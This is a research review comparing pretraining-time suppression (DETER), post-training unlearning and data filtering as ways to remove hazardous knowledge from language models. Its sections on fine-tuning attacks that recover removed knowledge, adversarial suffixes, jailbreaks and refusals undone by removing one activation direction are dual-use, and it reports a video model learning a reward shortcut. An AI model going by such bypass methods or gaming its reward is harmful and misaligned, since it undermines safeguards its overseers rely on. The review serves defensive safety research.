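Glarou and Jaggi trained models of 113, 224, 521 and 1,030 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and scored every document for medical content with a classifier.

They removed the highest-scoring documents, which made up 20% of the corpus's tokens. This deliberately wide cut caught 99% of the medical documents among the test documents, but only 45% of what it removed was medical. They then built a forget set from the highest-scoring documents that made up 5% of tokens, and 94% of these documents were medical. They used the forget set only in suppression steps, not in ordinary training.

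After every 50 ordinary training steps, DETER takes one step of gradient ascent on a batch from the forget set:

θ′ = θ + c ηₜ u

Here θ is the parameters, u is the optimizer's direction for raising the loss on the medical batch, and ηₜ is the current learning rate of ordinary pretraining. The suppression strength, c, was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest in the main runs. Pretraining then continues from θ′.

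DETER has no retain term because the 50 ordinary training steps between suppression steps protect other knowledge without adding compute. The suppression steps themselves add about 2%. The published batch size implies roughly 140 suppression steps for the smallest model and 1,260 for the largest, so the larger models also received many more updates suppressing medical knowledge.

Gradient ascent is crude, but it worked better than six alternatives at 113 million parameters. One alternative pulled the model's predictions on medical text towards those of its checkpoint from 5% of the way through pretraining, when the model still predicted mostly from the frequencies of words and short phrases.

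### Separate optimizer statistics

Muon and AdamW, the optimizers in these experiments, update the model using a running average of past gradients. AdamW also scales each parameter's update according to how large its past gradients have been. DETER keeps separate sets of these statistics for pretraining and suppression. If they were shared, a suppression step would partly follow the direction of the pretraining steps before it, and the pretraining steps after it would partly push the model away from medicine.

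The table compares the two arrangements. Losses are given as increases over a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The last column gives the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover medical knowledge, as a multiple of the amount needed after filtering alone.

| Model | Statistics | General text | Biology abstracts | Medical text | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M, Muon | separate | −0.02 | +0.57 | +0.47 | 1.66× |
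| 113M, Muon | shared | −0.01 | +25.60 | +10.99 | 1.62× |
| 113M, AdamW | separate | +0.07 | +0.75 | +0.75 | 1.93× |
| 113M, AdamW | shared | +0.05 | +14.13 | +13.83 | 1.79× |
| 224M, AdamW | separate | +0.09 | +2.02 | +8.11 | 3.35× |
| 224M, AdamW | shared | +0.09 | +54.10 | +25.23 | 2.47× |

Shared statistics made the suppression look far stronger, but the models recovered medicine at least as quickly. They also ruined the models' performance on biology. Guessing uniformly over 100,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 11.5, so a rise of 54 means the model was confidently wrong about nearly every word. Loss on general text barely changed.

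Even with separate statistics, the smallest models' loss rose at least as much on biology abstracts as on medical text, partly because the filter removed a lot of biology along with the medicine. But at 224 million parameters, medical loss rose four times as much as biology loss.

### Twenty times the fine-tuning

Glarou and Jaggi attacked each model by fine-tuning it on medical research text from PubMed, using whichever learning rate worked fastest, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the loss of a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. At 113 million parameters, models trained with suppression from the start of pretraining needed 3.05 times as many tokens as models trained with filtering alone. The ratio was 4.07 at 224 million parameters, 13.53 at 521 million and 20.36 at 1,030 million.

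| Method, at 1,030M parameters | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | PubMed tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

The first three results columns again show the rise in loss over the unfiltered model. For the questions, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the text of the right answer. RMU and DETER damaged medical answers by similar amounts, but DETER did less damage in biology and lasted nearly 14 times as long under attack.

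Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered model recovered in two or three steps and the suppressed one in about 51. The multiple of 20 is rough because the filtered model took so few steps. The suppressed model also needed little fine-tuning in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of its pretraining tokens.

However, PubMed loss may understate the resistance. When the suppressed 521-million-parameter model had caught up on PubMed text, its loss on medical questions was still 2.32 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.54 for the filtered model at the same point. The longer attack also damaged the suppressed model's general knowledge more than the filtered model's. The gap between the suppressed model's loss on general questions and the unfiltered model's grew from 0.28 to 0.71, while the filtered model's gap grew from 0.06 to 0.15.

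Running gradient ascent during pretraining was much more effective than running it afterwards. At 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi applied the same loss on the same documents to the finished filtered model, with a penalty for changing its predictions on other text. The resulting model needed only 1.06 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model, compared with 13.53 times for DETER, and both methods raised general loss by about the same amount.

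### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60%

Glarou and Jaggi began suppression after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. They kept the number of suppression steps the same by taking one every 50, 40 or 20 ordinary steps, respectively. They also lowered c for the later starts so that every model of a given size ended with about the same loss on general text. They didn't test the 20% start at 521 million parameters or vary the start time at 1,030 million.

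Filtering alone raises biology loss, so the last column of the table subtracts that rise at each size, leaving the rise caused by suppression.

| Size | Start | Fine-tuning needed, relative to filtering | Rise in loss on biology questions | Part of the rise beyond filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0% | 3.05× | 1.01 | 0.52 |
| 113M | 20% | 3.01× | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 113M | 60% | 3.67× | 1.18 | 0.69 |
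| 224M | 0% | 4.07× | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 224M | 20% | 6.11× | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 224M | 60% | 6.78× | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 521M | 0% | 13.53× | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 521M | 60% | 16.01× | 1.02 | 0.62 |

Starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining instead of at the beginning raised the fine-tuning multiple by 20%, 67% and 18% at the three model sizes, but it also increased the damage to biology at every size. At 521 million parameters, the part of that damage due to suppression doubled, while the fine-tuning multiple rose by 18%. The late start was stronger, but a more selective edit would have damaged biology less for the same effect on medicine.

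The results don't show whether the late start would still be more selective if the two starts were matched differently. The models are matched on general loss, which didn't reflect the collapse of biology in the optimizer comparison, and the results by start time don't include the loss on medical text before the attack, so the starts can't be compared at the same amount of forgetting. Glarou and Jaggi varied the suppression strength for the 60% start, but the main comparison has only one strength per size for the 0% start. Stronger suppression from the beginning might have matched the late start's resistance with no more damage to biology.

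The best tradeoff in the table came from starting suppression 20% of the way through pretraining in the 224-million-parameter model. This gained most of the resistance of the 60% start and reduced biology performance no more than suppressing from the beginning. In the 113-million-parameter model, the same delay added no resistance.

Glarou and Jaggi interpret the results as showing that early suppression becomes more attractive as models grow. At 521 million parameters, the 0% start kept about 85% of the late start's resistance and did less damage. But that share did not rise steadily with size, since it was 83% at 113 million parameters and 60% in the middle model. The extra biology damage from starting late is better evidence for a trend, because it grew with model size from 0.17 to 0.23 to 0.32.

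Each model was pretrained only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance. At 113 million parameters, the late start's advantage is about two fine-tuning steps. The biology test has only 454 questions, and the damage to the early-start model with 521 million parameters is 0.70 when averaged over four late checkpoints but 0.80 at the final checkpoint alone. The late start did more damage to biology at all three sizes, though, so that result is less likely to be due to chance.

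### Why a late start might be stronger

Glarou and Jaggi suggest that medicine is not yet distinct from other subjects early in pretraining, and that larger models may form a distinct representation of it after a smaller share of their training, which would make early suppression workable for them. Wybitul and colleagues found that unlearning does less damage to separated subjects, which makes part of this explanation plausible.

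They did not test this on the models' internal representations. The explanation also seems to predict that early starts should harm neighbouring subjects more, but the early-start models did better on biology at every size. Those models had longer to repair the damage, so their final losses can't show how much harm the first suppression steps did. Measuring biology loss just before and after individual steps, at several points in training, would show that harm directly.

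Recency is a simpler explanation. If ordinary training gradually weakens suppression, then suppression steps near the end will count for more than those near the beginning, whatever the state of the model's concepts. Glarou and Jaggi ran a control that seems to bear on this, in which they suppressed a 113-million-parameter model every 20 steps from the very start, the same frequency as in the 60% run. This model took two and a half times as many suppression steps, yet it needed 2.77 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model, compared with 3.67 times for the late start. More frequent steps therefore don't explain the late start's advantage.

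The control still doesn't rule out recency. To keep general loss the same, the researchers had to set its suppression strength at 2.2, while the late-start run used 3.8. Over the last 40% of pretraining, both models suppressed equally often, but the late-start model did so about 1.7 times as strongly. The late start may have worked better simply because it allowed stronger suppression at the end.

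Recency alone can't fully explain durability either, because gradient ascent on the finished model is as recent as an edit can be, and its effect was the least durable. Suppression seems to need ordinary training alongside it, perhaps because the ordinary steps restore general ability while each new suppression step keeps medicine suppressed.

Pretraining starts with a short warm-up and then lowers the learning rate towards a tenth of its peak, and suppression uses the same schedule multiplied by c. According to the published rates, the late-start run's total suppression learning rate was roughly a third of the early-start run's at 113 million parameters, and about a quarter at 521 million. The late start therefore produced more resistance with a much smaller total learning rate. Early suppression updates could be mostly wasted, or the same update could change an older model more, which would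 fit Springer and colleagues' finding that longer-trained models are more sensitive to disturbance.

Model capacity alone might explain the trend with size. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) studied networks that learn one dataset before another. In some of its experiments, small image classifiers first trained on real pictures with random labels. This teaches the network nothing useful and can hinder later learning, but wider networks were less affected. If early gradient ascent is a similar handicap, a larger model would have more capacity to recover from it, so the start time would matter less even if the model separated medicine from biology no better than a smaller one does.

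The two accounts make different predictions about checkpoints saved before suppression begins. If separation is the cause, medicine and biology should overlap less at 60% of pretraining than at 0% or 20%, and the overlap should fall sooner in larger models. If capacity is the cause, the overlap need not change.

### A subject the model had hardly learned

Because the filter removed 99% of medical documents, the models knew little medicine even when suppression started 60% of the way through pretraining. DETER kept them from learning it from the documents the filter missed or from later fine-tuning. Starting DETER late is therefore not equivalent to editing a late checkpoint of an ordinary model, which would already have learned the concept well.

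In an experiment closer to the ordinary case, Glarou and Jaggi ran suppression on the unfiltered corpus at 113 million parameters, so the model learned medicine in ordinary steps and lost it in suppression steps. This still made medicine harder to recover than filtering alone did, but it raised general loss considerably more than suppression with filtering. They expect the conflict between the two kinds of step to worsen with size, since a larger model may have room to satisfy both and keep its medical knowledge. All of these runs began suppression 60% of the way through training, so they can't show whether the start time matters more or less for a subject the model does know.

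Filtering also explains why starting later can make other interventions less effective. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) delayed their filter by 40% of training, and it became about ten times less effective. Without a filter, the model learns the subject in the meantime. DETER filters from the first step regardless of when suppression starts, so starting suppression late doesn't give the model extra time to learn medicine.

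### Starting safety training at different times

DETER took its start times from Sam and colleagues, who were trying to change how a model behaves rather than what it knows. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful text in a safer context, added examples of refusals and marked harmful passages with a special tag. Until these interventions began, the models were trained only on safe text.

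With ordinary sampling, the models whose intervention started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave the safest answers, both before and after instruction tuning. The model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe. The differences were clearest after the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The model with the 20% start was the safest after this fine-tuning.

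Starting the interventions at the beginning gave the safest results with a different way of generating text, SafeBeam, which drafts ten continuations at once and discards the half most likely to lead to the harmful tag. Sam and colleagues suggest that longer exposure to the tags makes the model's link between the tag and harmful content more reliable. The pattern differed for adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an attacker optimises to make the model comply. With SafeBeam, the 20% and 60% starts resisted them best, while with ordinary sampling the start time made no noticeable difference.

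Glarou and Jaggi cite this work as showing that earlier safety interventions generally improve robustness to later fine-tuning. That claim matches the SafeBeam results but not the results with ordinary sampling.

Unlike Glarou and Jaggi, Sam and colleagues also examined the models' internals. They trained a simple classifier on the final layer's activations to tell 500 safe passages from 500 unsafe ones, then tested it on other passages. Starting earlier made the two kinds of text easier to separate, slightly without the harmful tags and markedly with them.

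Sam and colleagues examined all of these models after the same amount of training, so the separation comes from what the models trained on, not from longer training. But a model that starts at 0% also sees far more tagged text than one that starts at 60%. Sam and colleagues point out that robustness doesn't rise steadily with the amount of intervention text, which is a fair argument that quantity alone can't explain the safety results. The argument is weaker for separation, which did rise with earlier starts. The models with the cleanest separation were also not the most robust under ordinary sampling. This study therefore gives little support to the link between separate representations and durable edits, which the explanation for DETER depends on.

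### Recent training and durable training

Other experiments on timing suggest why a late intervention can look strong without changing the model deeply. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short moral reflections into about 10% of the training documents, either throughout pretraining or only in its closing stage. Both kinds of model trained on the same text, so timing was the main difference. Among models with 3 billion parameters, those that saw the reflections from the start followed the researchers' written principles more closely and chose the risky option in moral dilemmas less often. The gap in risky choices was 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 points in a smaller experiment.

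The closing-stage models did as well or better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure strengthens refusals. The refusals were shallow, because removing one direction from the activations destroyed jailbreak resistance in every model, whereas the models with an early start kept their lead on the moral tests.

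*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for synthetic text about how AI systems behave. Adding this text only near the end of pretraining changed a base model's behaviour more than spreading it throughout. After further training as an assistant, it was less clear which timing had more effect. Models that had seen the text throughout gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for those that saw it in the final 1% of training.

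When models see data also affects how well they keep ordinary knowledge. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained 135-million-parameter models on a fixed amount of music text, mixing some into pretraining and saving the rest for a dedicated stage afterwards. The more they mixed into pretraining, the worse the models predicted music text at the end of the dedicated stage, but the better they predicted it after fine-tuning on chemistry. The best overall split put some of the music text in each stage. Mixing instruction-following text into pretraining also helped models retain it, though those experiments did not fix the total amount.

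DETER found that suppression lasted longer under fine-tuning when it started later, the opposite of what we would expect if suppression followed the same rule. Differences in design may explain this. DETER's early-start models kept receiving suppression steps until the end of pretraining, so the paper didn't test early suppression followed by a long stretch of ordinary training. Its late-start models received suppression steps mixed with ordinary text throughout the last 40% of pretraining, which resembles Feng and colleagues' early mixing more than their dedicated final stage.

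## Can more training make a concept harder to remove?

By the end of pretraining, a model has been trained on a common fact many times and has had many chances to link it to other things it has learned. Several research groups have found that such knowledge is harder to remove, or that removing it damages more of the model. But hardly any of them varied the stage of training. They compared common facts with rare ones, or pretrained knowledge with fine-tuned knowledge, so their results apply to checkpoints only if those differences resemble those between an early checkpoint and a late one.

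### Common facts and rare facts

Krishnan and colleagues trained four GPT-2 models, ranging from 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people in them. One sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others, in differently worded biographies that gave the same facts. The researchers then used only questions and answers to make the models unlearn one detail, such as the employer, for either this common group or an equally large rare group.

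Questions alone would not have revealed the effect of frequency. In the smallest model, accuracy on the target questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model continued a biography from its opening, its accuracy was about 20 points higher for the common group than for the rare one. Much of the knowledge in the common group remained, although the model no longer produced it when asked a question.

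Larger models lost the ability to answer the target questions while keeping more of the biographies, so question-based tests overstate forgetting most in the largest models. Training a model to reply "I don't know" showed no effect of frequency, but it also removed almost nothing, as biography accuracy stayed at 98% or above for both groups.

The same pattern appeared with real facts in OLMo-7B. Krishnan and colleagues counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred within 200 tokens of each other in the pretraining corpus. They then unlearned 100 facts from either a common group or a rare one. The common facts had occurred at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. For the same loss of general performance, the model forgot the common facts less. Even when it stopped giving the right answer to a paraphrased question, its score on a true-or-false version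 never dropped below 99%.

This comparison holds the damage fixed, so it is evidence about selectivity as well as resistance. *The Silence of the Facts* (2026) supports the same conclusion, using 11,600 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Popular entities were harder to remove from larger models, and removing them often damaged related knowledge. Rare facts were much easier to remove, with no side effects.

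It's less clear whether a single fact becomes harder to remove as training proceeds. A common fact appears more times than a rare one and makes up a larger share of the training text. During pretraining, each fact's count rises but its share stays roughly constant. If resistance to removal depends on the count, facts will become harder to remove at later checkpoints. If it depends on the share, the stage of training may make little difference. Krishnan and colleagues compared facts within finished models, where facts with higher counts also have larger shares, so this comparison doesn't separate the two.

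### Knowledge from pretraining and from fine-tuning

The largest reported difference comes from *PULSE*, in which Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that handles images and text. In one experiment, they fine-tuned it on 100 fictional people and then made it forget 50 of them. In another, they made it forget 20 real celebrities whom it had learned well in pretraining. The model's score on MMBench, a test of general skills such as recognising objects and reading charts, fell by at most about 10% from its original value after removing the fictional people, and by over 90% after removing the celebrities.

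Kawakami and colleagues suggest that the model learns relationships between a celebrity and other entities during pretraining, which makes it hard to remove only the celebrity. They did not test this, and other differences could have contributed. The two groups contained different numbers of people, and the celebrities were the ones the model knew best. The researchers mention using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, only in the experiments on fictional people. If the celebrity experiment changed all the parameters, that alone might explain much of the collapse.

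Their other results show that the outcome depends heavily on the removal procedure. When they removed the same 50 fictional people in five batches of ten, the model had lost nearly all its general ability by the end, even though this knowledge came from fine-tuning. With gradient ascent, the MMBench score fell from 75.1 to 48.8 when the edit could change only the language model, but only to 71.1 when it could also change the projection that connects the image encoder to the language model.

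Chew and colleagues made a closer comparison by pairing real faces with synthetic identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. They used LoRA throughout and the same unlearning settings for both halves of each pair. Accuracy on the fine-tuned concepts collapsed within the first pass through the forget data, while accuracy on the pretrained ones declined much more slowly. This held for two models, though the gap was smaller when averaged over eight unlearning methods. The accuracy curves don't show how much other knowledge the models lost.

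Unlearning also affects pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently in text-only models. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearning facts directly from a pretrained model was unstable, and that the model tended either to relearn the facts or to lose much else. Fine-tuning the model on the target facts first made forgetting smoother and retention 10–50% higher. So more training on a fact doesn't always make it harder to remove. The fine-tuning may have put the facts into a form that unlearning could change more easily.

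The order of training also matters. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in four orders, with the dataset that taught the model to refuse unsafe requests coming first, second, third or last. They then applied the same unlearning procedure to the refusals. The table shows how far the average log probability of a refusal fell after one pass of gradient ascent, so a higher number means more forgetting.

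| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 1B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

Across the five models and three unlearning methods, refusals learned last were forgotten least in 13 of 15 cases. In the largest Qwen model, these refusals even became more likely after unlearning.

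Results from Yu and colleagues suggest that recent learning is slow to remove, but those from Chew and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned facts, which the model also learned last, disappear quickly. The targets were very different, since a refusal is one response that fits many prompts and an invented landmark is an isolated fact. Still, the conflict is a reason not to treat fine-tuned knowledge as a stand-in for knowledge learned late in training, because fine-tuned knowledge is usually also narrow and lightly practised.

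### When removal has to cost something

The lower bound that Chew and colleagues prove for the damage from forgetting applies to pretrained knowledge. Let θ₀ be the model's parameters, δ the change that an edit makes to them and |δ| the size of that change. The target score measures how well the model knows the concept, and the edit has to lower it by at least γ. The proof rests on these assumptions, which need hold only near θ₀:

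- The target score changes by at most K for each unit of change in the parameters.
- The model is close to its best on retained knowledge, so the slope of the retained score at θ₀ is at most ε₀.
- Moving the parameters by δ leaves the retained score at least (μ/2)|δ|² below what its slope at θ₀ would predict, whatever the direction of δ.
- The required forgetting is large enough that γ/K exceeds 2ε₀/μ.

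By the first assumption, the parameters have to move a distance of at least γ/K. The second and third assumptions then put the damage at

damage ≥ (μ/2)|δ|² − ε₀|δ|

The fourth ensures the right-hand side is positive and keeps growing beyond that distance. Substituting the shortest possible move, |δ| = γ/K, gives their bound, μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K. For fine-tuned knowledge no assumptions are needed, because restoring the parameters from before fine-tuning removes the knowledge with no loss in performance relative to that earlier model.

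The result depends mainly on the third assumption, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is strong. It rules out any direction in which the parameters could move without harming retained knowledge. But large networks have far more parameters than they need to fit their data, and Yu and colleagues' theory assumes that such models can move in many directions with negligible effect on their predictions. The part about fine-tuning is also weaker than it looks, because a harmless edit exists but an unlearning method may not find it, as Kawakami and colleagues showed with five batches.

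The bound helps separate two ways training could matter. As the model learns more about a concept, removing it completely requires a larger γ, which raises the minimum damage. At a fixed γ, the leading term depends on μ/K². Springer and colleagues' finding that random noise harms longer-trained models more suggests that μ rises with training. But K, the sensitivity of the target knowledge, may rise too, and if K² rose faster than μ, the minimum damage for the same amount of forgetting would fall. Chew and colleagues did not estimate μ or K at different checkpoints.

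### Does memorisation make forgetting easier?

In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) theoretically analyse an unlearning method that lowers the loss on retain data while raising it on forget data. They approximate each example's loss around a fully trained solution as a bowl that is steep in some directions and flat in others. They then ask whether the small, noisy steps of unlearning leave the model near the bottom, so that unlearning fails, or push it away.

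The answer depends on coherence, written σ, which is high when the steep directions of different examples line up. In that case the pushes from the forget and retain data run along the same directions with opposite signs and largely cancel. Chang and Khanna prove that the model leaves its solution if

λ ≥ √2 σ / (η[(1 − α) n_f √(n_r/B − 1) + α n_r √(n_f/B − 1)])

Here λ is the greatest steepness of a weighted average of the forget and retain losses, η is the learning rate, α is the weight on forgetting, B is the batch size, and n_f and n_r are the numbers of forget and retain examples. Higher coherence raises the threshold and makes the model harder to move.

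They connect this to memorisation using artificial data in which every example mixes a shared signal with its own random noise. If the signal is weak, a small network memorises the noise. The noise in different examples points in nearly unrelated directions, so coherence is low and forgetting is easy. If the signal is strong, the network learns it, and the examples are harder to remove as a group. The predicted effect is modest, since the upper bounds on coherence for the two extremes differ by a factor of about two at most.

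Chang and Khanna also trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs with different amounts of added noise. After 300 unlearning steps, the loss on the photographs to be forgotten averaged 0.39 for the model trained with the least noise and 1.49 for the one trained with the most, though repeated runs varied widely. They don't report the loss on the retained photographs for this test, so the model trained with the most noise forgot faster but not necessarily more selectively. Liang and Li found that grokked classifiers, which generalise better than earlier checkpoints, could also be easier to edit, so better generalisation apparently doesn't always make a model harder to edit.

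Other researchers found the reverse for memorised examples. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) summarises 2024 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that highly memorised examples were substantially harder to remove from ResNet image classifiers. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) ranks images by how strongly a model has memorised them, and likewise treats the most memorised ones as the hardest to forget. Khanna co-wrote both of the papers that seem to disagree.

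Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of successful removal. In this second line of work, a model has memorised an example if it would handle the example differently had it never trained on it. A typical photograph of a cat is hardly memorised, because a model trained without it would still recognise the cat, so removing it should change almost nothing. A strange photograph with a misleading label is highly memorised, and the edit has to undo everything the model learned from it. Chang and Khanna instead measure forgetting by how much the loss rises, without comparing it to the loss of a model that never saw the data. By that measure the typical photograph is harder to forget, because raising its loss means damaging what the model knows about cats.

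Another difference is that Chang and Khanna compare whole models trained on clean or noisy data, while the others compare examples within one model. They also caution that word-for-word memorisation in language models may involve other mechanisms. A concept such as virology is closer to the typical cat, because many documents support it and the knowledge generalises. If Chang and Khanna's analysis carried over, virology would be harder to remove from a model that had learned it better during pretraining.

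Memorisation can also help by keeping information that deletion requires. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) considers methods that receive only the trained model and the data to forget. Suppose a learner outputs only the smallest positive example in its dataset. Two datasets that share this example but have different second-smallest ones produce identical models. Once the shared example is deleted, the correct outputs differ, so no method of this kind can get both right. For datasets of n points drawn from N possible values, ordinary training keeps about log(N/n) bits of information, while supporting the deletion of up to m points takes on the order of m log(N/n) bits. The result also covers methods that only approximate a retrained model, with some allowance for the error. But it concerns the deletion of individual data points, and it doesn't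 apply if the editor also has retain data, as most methods for removing concepts do.

Examples that are hard to unlearn seem to use different internal structure. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) traced the circuits behind a model's answers about TOFU's fictional authors. Answers that survived unlearning tended to rely on longer circuits in later layers. They then chose a hard forget set and an easy one, with circuits resembling those of the hardest and easiest answers to unlearn. The average forgetting score across four methods was 57.8 on the standard set, 43.7 on the hard set and 61.1 on the easy set.

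Accuracy on retained authors and on general knowledge was also about 2.4 points lower in each case for the hard set than for the standard set. The hard facts were therefore less selectively editable, as well as more resistant to removal. But they all came from the same fine-tuned model, and Cheng and colleagues did not follow any circuit through training. Yao and colleagues found that circuits for new concepts grew denser as a model learned them, but did not test whether this made the concepts harder to remove.

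### A correction that worked better early

An experiment on behaviour comes closer to varying the stage of training. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos, rewarding it for correct answers. A model can sometimes answer correctly without following the video, by guessing from the question and individual frames. Xu measured this shortcut by shuffling the frames and counting how often the model gave the same answer. The 640 test questions were about the order of events, so shuffling should often have changed the answer.

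The share of unchanged answers stayed around 0.75 to 0.78 until about step 16, then rose to about 0.91 by roughly step 24. In a second run with a different random seed, it rose at the same point. Xu then trained checkpoints from before, during and after the rise for 50 more steps each, with a penalty for answers that were correct but unaffected by the shuffling.

| Checkpoint | Share of unchanged answers during or after the correction |
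|---|---|
| Before the rise | 0.60 at the end |
| During the rise | about 0.74 to 0.78 |
| After the rise | about 0.78 to 0.88 throughout |

Xu describes this as a critical window for intervention. The endpoints exaggerate the contrast because the late checkpoint started higher. The early correction lowered the share by about 0.15 to 0.18, and the late one by about 0.03 to 0.13. The late correction may also have needed more time. In a separate run that applied the same penalty from the start, the shortcut still formed, peaking at 0.89, and then fell to 0.67 within 150 steps.

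The study covers one model and one kind of penalty. In the longer runs, the penalty lowered accuracy on the test questions from 0.82 to 0.61, a drop that Xu attributes mainly to the loss of lucky guesses. Xu doesn't report how accuracy changed in each of the three corrections, so we can't compare the selectivity of the early and late ones. A habit that forms within a dozen steps of reinforcement learning is also very different from a subject that a model learns over trillions of tokens of pretraining.

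### More distinct and more connected at once

Planting invented facts in a pretraining run would let a researcher separate the effect of training stage from the effects of how often and how recently a fact appeared in the data. Some facts could appear 100 times near the start, others 100 times near the end, and a third group 1,000 times throughout. Applying the same edit to checkpoints along the run would then show whether resistance to editing depends on the number of exposures, their recency or the stage of training. Real subjects can't be used this way because exposures to them accumulate throughout training.

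Even this design would leave open what it means for a concept to be well separated. Suppose that, as training proceeds, a model starts to use a separate set of neurons for virology, but also relies on them to predict news about vaccines or a novel about a plague. Virology would then be more distinct from football but more connected to vaccine news, so editing those neurons would harm the model's predictions about football less than it would have early in training, and its predictions about vaccine news more.

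Some of that second kind of harm is unavoidable. A model that never saw any virology would also predict vaccine news less well, so even an edit that matched such a model perfectly would reduce performance on adjacent data. An imprecise edit would do further damage. Separating the two requires comparing the edited model with a model never trained on the concept, on the adjacent subjects as well as the forget data. Kawakami and colleagues had no such model for their celebrities, so we can't tell how much of their 90% loss was unavoidable, though it's hard to believe that a model would be unable to recognise objects just because it had never seen 20 famous people.

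The trend with training could therefore depend on whether researchers measure damage on general text or on adjacent subjects. Glarou and Jaggi's late-start models may be an example, because their biology performance suffered more for the same loss on general text.

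## Should hazardous knowledge be filtered out before training or removed afterwards?

If edits became more precise as a model trained, a developer would have a good reason not to filter the training data. She could train on everything, wait until the model represented virology separately from the rest of biology, and then remove that knowledge from the finished model with little damage to other subjects. She wouldn't need to label billions of documents or predict which subjects would turn out to be dangerous. The model would also keep the harmless skills it had learned from virology papers, such as how to read a table of results.

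This plan works only if the late edit is precise, removes the subject completely and survives attempts to undo it. Its precision is unproven, because the best evidence comes from small image classifiers trained far longer than usual. Complete removal may do more damage late in training, when the model has learned more virology that it could lose. Durability is the weakest point, since modest fine-tuning undoes even a gentle method such as RMU.

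The main alternative to editing hazardous knowledge out of a trained model is to filter it out of the data before training. A perfect filter and a perfect edit would produce nearly the same model, so the choice depends on how each fails in practice.

### What filtering achieves

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they removed text on dual-use biology from the training data. They then tested each model's knowledge with fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Their filter flags every document that contains at least two terms from a keyword list. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those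 it classified as harmless. The entire filtering process used less than 1% as much compute as training.

The filtered models did no better than chance when judging each candidate answer separately, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall. They did somewhat better when given all the options at once, perhaps because the options contain clues. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

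They then fine-tuned the models on specialised biology papers. The filtered models still resisted learning hazardous biology after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the methods applied after training withstood. The main comparison was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to change the direction of its activations on text about the knowledge to be removed. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but the same fine-tuning taught the filtered models no hazardous biology.

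Removing a whole document discards useful text when only one paragraph concerns the subject, so Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, using medical knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A classifier marks the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model still receives the marked tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaces them in the input as well.

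At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with the stricter version predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute, compared with about one 30th for document filtering. The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, because the smallest model in the series, at 61 million parameters, would have used roughly a thousandth of the largest one's compute. Filtering also reduced scores on two sets of medical exam questions to near chance. It lowered biology scores slightly and did not clearly lower scores in other subjects.

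Filtering also involves a tradeoff between removing unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on data from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same rise in loss on medical text, which the filters targeted, token filtering raised loss on biology text less than document filtering did.

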